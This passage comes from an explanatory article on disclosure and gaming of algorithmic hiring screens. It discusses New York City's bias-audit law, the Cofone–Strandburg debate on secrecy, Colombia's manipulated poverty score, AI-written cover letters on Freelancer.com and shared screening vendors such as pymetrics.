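These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An employer with no notice online may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may notify candidates by email. Two employers can use the same model and have different duties because they give its score different weight.

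Employers also have a reason to say nothing. The largest fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios between groups' selection rates above 0.8; in the United States, ratios below that usually raise concern. Employers with worse results may have kept them private, or most of the tools may have passed. Because employers choose whether to disclose, comparing those that post notices with those that don't would be poor evidence of how disclosure affects applicants.

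Enforcement was weak at first. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a New York State Comptroller review of the two years to June 2025. The city department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

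This may be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, warns that the department has more staff and money and is paying attention to algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

### Whether gaming justifies secrecy

Legal scholars disagree about how often the risk of gaming is a good reason to keep a rule secret. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that a tax authority may need to hide part of how it chooses whom to audit, and that protecting trade secrets or personal data may also justify secrecy in some commercial decisions. Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky later formalised the concern about gaming. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg replied in 2019 that disclosure makes harmful gaming likely only in limited circumstances.

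In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) repeat the four conditions that they think must all hold for disclosure to seriously increase harmful gaming. The table applies these conditions to the running example.

| Condition | Chess club | Statistics course |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is an imperfect stand-in for what the employer wants | Yes | Yes |
| Applicants can change it | Yes | Yes |
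| Changing it is worth what it costs them | Yes | If the course is cheap enough |
| Changing it doesn't make them better qualified | Yes | No, if they learn from it |

By this test, the firm has a reason to hide that the club counts, but no reason to hide that the course does. In Wang and colleagues' model, however, the employer can gain from disclosure even when everyone games the club, because able applicants then have to take the course. Cofone and Strandburg cite this result.

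They also claim that accurate proxies are usually hard to game. Their example is a charity that wants employees devoted to community service and screens for volunteering. If it requires five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, few people without that devotion will qualify, and few would volunteer that much just to get the job. If it requires only ten hours in total, anyone can qualify, but meeting the requirement would be a poor sign of devotion even if nobody gamed it.

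The argument depends on the same difference in costs as Spence's model. Volunteering ten hours a week for five years takes about 2,600 hours. For someone who values their time at $15 an hour and gets nothing else out of volunteering, that costs $39,000, compared with $150 for the short version. It costs a devoted person much less, because they would have done most of it anyway.

A proxy can be accurate because nobody has yet had a reason to fake it. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a gang's hideout. Being seen there is excellent evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves. They consider such cases rare, but such proxies may be more common in hiring, where an algorithm can search thousands of résumé details for anything that predicts performance. In Wang and colleagues' model, chess club membership could be a highly accurate proxy and still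 take almost no effort to copy.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that gaming an inaccurate proxy hardly matters, because so many of the rejected applicants are qualified that those who adapt may be correcting the screen's mistakes. That depends on how many applicants are qualified. In the running example, 12 of the 54 applicants outside the club have high ability. If all 54 joined and the employer kept hiring every member, it would correct 12 mistakes and make 42 new ones. If membership were unrelated to ability, with half of each type in the club, the employer would correct 20 mistakes and make 30 new ones, because most applicants have low ability. A useless proxy is still safe to disclose, but that is because the employer has no information to lose.

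The 2026 article mainly argues that an employer with far more good applicants than jobs may tolerate a screen that wrongly rejects many qualified women, and then cite gaming as a reason to keep it secret. Such an employer loses almost nothing by turning away some good applicants, whereas interviewing unsuitable ones is expensive. Cofone and Strandburg propose that regulators start with error rates for each group, which employers can reveal without helping anyone game the screen. If the rates differ between groups, the employer would have to justify its secrecy or disclose more.

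This would be difficult in hiring, because an employer rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. To find out, it would have to hire some of them at random or follow their careers elsewhere. Selection rates are easier to collect, but they aren't enough by themselves to identify which rejections were mistakes.

Employers can also disclose too much, since in Wang and colleagues' model disclosure sometimes raises profit but lowers total surplus. Cofone and Strandburg accept that keeping a gameable proxy secret is sometimes best for society, when a better proxy would be too expensive. They therefore disagree with defenders of secrecy partly about which side should have to prove its case.

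They take trade secrecy most seriously for accurate proxies, which often reflect real investment and which competitors would like to copy. If they are right about both secrecy and gaming, disclosure exposes employers with the best screens to a greater risk of copying by competitors than of gaming by applicants.

### A formula that officials learned

Colombia's poverty score is a clear case, from outside hiring, of gaming after a formula became known. From the mid-1990s, the government used a household survey called Sisbén to score families from 0 to 100. Families below a cutoff could get benefits such as subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover examined the distribution of these scores over time.

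Poverty doesn't change suddenly at a cutoff, so about as many families should score just above it as just below. After local officials received the formula in the late 1990s, many more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it. Camacho and Conover also found that this gap was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that some politicians traded eligibility for votes.

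The release of the formula was not randomized, so other changes at the time could have affected the scores. But it is hard to think of another change that would move families across this cutoff. The pattern also fits the earlier examples with a published cutoff, where people who need only a few more points have the most reason to game their scores.

Most of the gaming seems to have come from officials, who could alter the recorded answers without any change in how the families lived. Recruitment agencies and résumé writers could do something similar for job applicants, so a firm that tells only its recruiters how the screen works may still see gaming. Colombia's experience can't show whether disclosure would also lead to investment, because the score did not reward families for becoming more productive.

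### When AI made tailored letters cheap

Job applications changed in a similar way when applicants began using AI to write them. Cui and colleagues studied Freelancer.com's introduction of a one-click tool that writes a letter tailored to the job post. The platform launched it without warning in April 2023, and only for workers on its more expensive plans. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after it.

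Tailoring here means how closely a letter's words match those of the job post, with more weight on distinctive words. Cui and colleagues estimated the tool's effect by comparing changes among workers who had access to it with changes among those who didn't.

| Outcome | Change after the launch |
|---|---|
| Tailoring, workers with access | Up 0.16 standard deviations |
| Tailoring, letters written with the tool | Up 1.31 standard deviations |
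| Chance of a callback, workers with access | Up 5.2% |
| Correlation between tailoring and callbacks | Down 52% |
| Correlation between reputation score and callbacks | Up 22% |

The estimate for callbacks is fragile. The changes in the last two rows also come from comparing the market before and after the launch, so they could partly reflect the release of GPT-4 a month earlier. That matters for judging the effect of this particular tool, but less for judging the effect of easy access to AI writing. In a laboratory experiment that avoids this timing problem, Cowgill and colleagues (2026), cited by Cui and colleagues, also found that generative AI can make screening less accurate.

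The tool increased tailoring most for workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored. Employers had been relying on differences between letters, and the tool narrowed them. For instance, if the tool always produces a letter worth 8 out of 10, workers who used to write letters worth 3 and 7 now look the same. In Qian and Yu's model, a similar loss of information comes instead from growing differences in how well applicants polish.

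Tailoring lost value even in letters that workers wrote without the tool. An employer who couldn't tell which letters were written with it had to trust them all less. Experienced employers reacted more strongly than inexperienced ones, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like. The correlation between tailoring and getting an offer became negative.

This closely resembles the chess club case after disclosure, when membership stops helping even those who were already members. But workers already knew employers liked tailored letters, so the evidence compares a known proxy that is hard to copy with one that is easy to copy. It can't show what happens when an employer reveals a proxy applicants didn't know about.

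In the running example, making the disclosed chess club free instead of costly lowers the employer's profit but benefits both types of applicant. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, able workers lost jobs to less able ones. The results differ partly because the employer in Wang's model can hire everyone who is worth the wage, so a low-ability hire doesn't take a job from anyone else. On Freelancer.com, the average job attracts about 51 bids, and a worker who wins one usually keeps others from getting it. The simulation is probably the better guide for an employer with few vacancies.

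The effects in the first five months were milder than the complete loss of information in that simulation. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion, bids or wages, though they call this result preliminary. Employers still had other information and relied on it more, especially the platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews and also determines the order in which bids appear. Some employers may have weighed reputations more carefully, while others may just have looked only at the bids near the top of the list.

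Either way, established workers are likely to gain and newcomers to lose. This is the biggest difference from the two-feature model, in which applicants who lose the chess club as an advantage can take the statistics course instead. A newcomer on Freelancer.com can earn a reputation only by getting hired, so an able newcomer loses a way to stand out and may have no practical way to replace it. If employers had turned to a skills test instead, the incentive to invest would have been much closer to the one in the model.

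Effort still seems to count. Most workers sent the AI's draft with little or no editing, but those who had written better letters before the tool arrived spent longer revising it. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for letters written with the tool. Editing may improve the letter, but workers may also spend more time on the jobs that suit them best.

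### When many employers share a vendor

Many employers buy their screens from the same few vendors, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that each employer has its own. Bommasani and colleagues note that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, as of May 2023. Their data come from pymetrics, whose games screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and 42 of the models screened applicants at more than one company. If a company published a model it shared with others, it would also disclose how they screen applicants.

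Extending the running example shows how this might affect investment. Suppose two employers, A and B, both value the statistics course, which again costs 0.5 and 0.8. The same hundred people apply to both, each can take only one job, and anyone with two offers chooses at random. The employers either use separate proxies that are related only through ability, or share one proxy from the same vendor. The table gives profits per hundred applicants in the equilibrium that applicants like best.

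| Proxies | Both employers keep them secret | Only A discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Nobody takes the course; A earns 2.9, B earns 2.9 | Nobody takes the course; A earns 0, B earns 10 |
| Shared | Nobody takes the course; A earns 5, B earns 5 | Everyone takes the course; A earns 15, B earns 15 |

With separate proxies, a high-ability applicant who skips the course still has a 70% chance of a job at B. The course adds only 30 percentage points, which doesn't justify its cost of 0.5. A therefore loses its proxy without encouraging investment, and B can hire people who would otherwise have gone to A. With a shared proxy, A's disclosure makes B's screen useless as well, so the course becomes the only way to get either job. One employer's disclosure can therefore encourage more investment when employers share a vendor.

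B does well here only because the course is also useful in its jobs. If it weren't, B would lose its proxy without getting more productive workers. Its profit would fall from 5 to zero, while A would hire all hundred applicants and earn 30. A vendor's other clients might therefore want a contract that stops any of them from publishing what the screen rewards. Without one, each would have to consider that a competitor could disclose the proxy first.

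Pymetrics trained a separate model for most positions, so the same way of playing its games could help an applicant with one employer and hurt them with another. It also stored each applicant's results and reused them if that person applied elsewhere within 330 days. If a trading firm disclosed that it favors people who take risks in the games, an applicant might play more boldly than they otherwise would. If they then applied to an insurer that prefers caution within that period, the insurer would judge them on the results they had tailored to the trading firm.

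Reusing results also weakens the incentive to invest. Someone who was turned down for poor planning and then got better at it might have to wait up to 330 days to show the improvement in the games. But the rule also makes gaming by trial and error much slower. A vendor that wanted disclosure to encourage learning could let applicants replay the games sooner, though this would also give them more chances to practise the games rather than the skills being measured.

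When employers share a vendor, some applicants can also be rejected everywhere they apply. Among applicants who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect by chance. Some of this could be because weak applicants do badly everywhere. But when the researchers used the stored results to simulate everyone applying to every position, at least one model recommended each applicant. Applicants would have to apply to 25 positions for the share rejected everywhere to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

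The disclosures required in New York City might not reveal such problems, because a bias audit can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of work. Across all pymetrics applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants, under US employment guidelines, in 10.6% of the positions with enough data.

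Unlike any single employer, a shared vendor could tell applicants which open positions its models would recommend them for, without explaining what each model rewards. People whom the models now reject everywhere they apply could then apply where they have a chance. They could do little to game the results, since the vendor would already have their gameplay data, but they might pass on what they had learned to friends who had not yet played.
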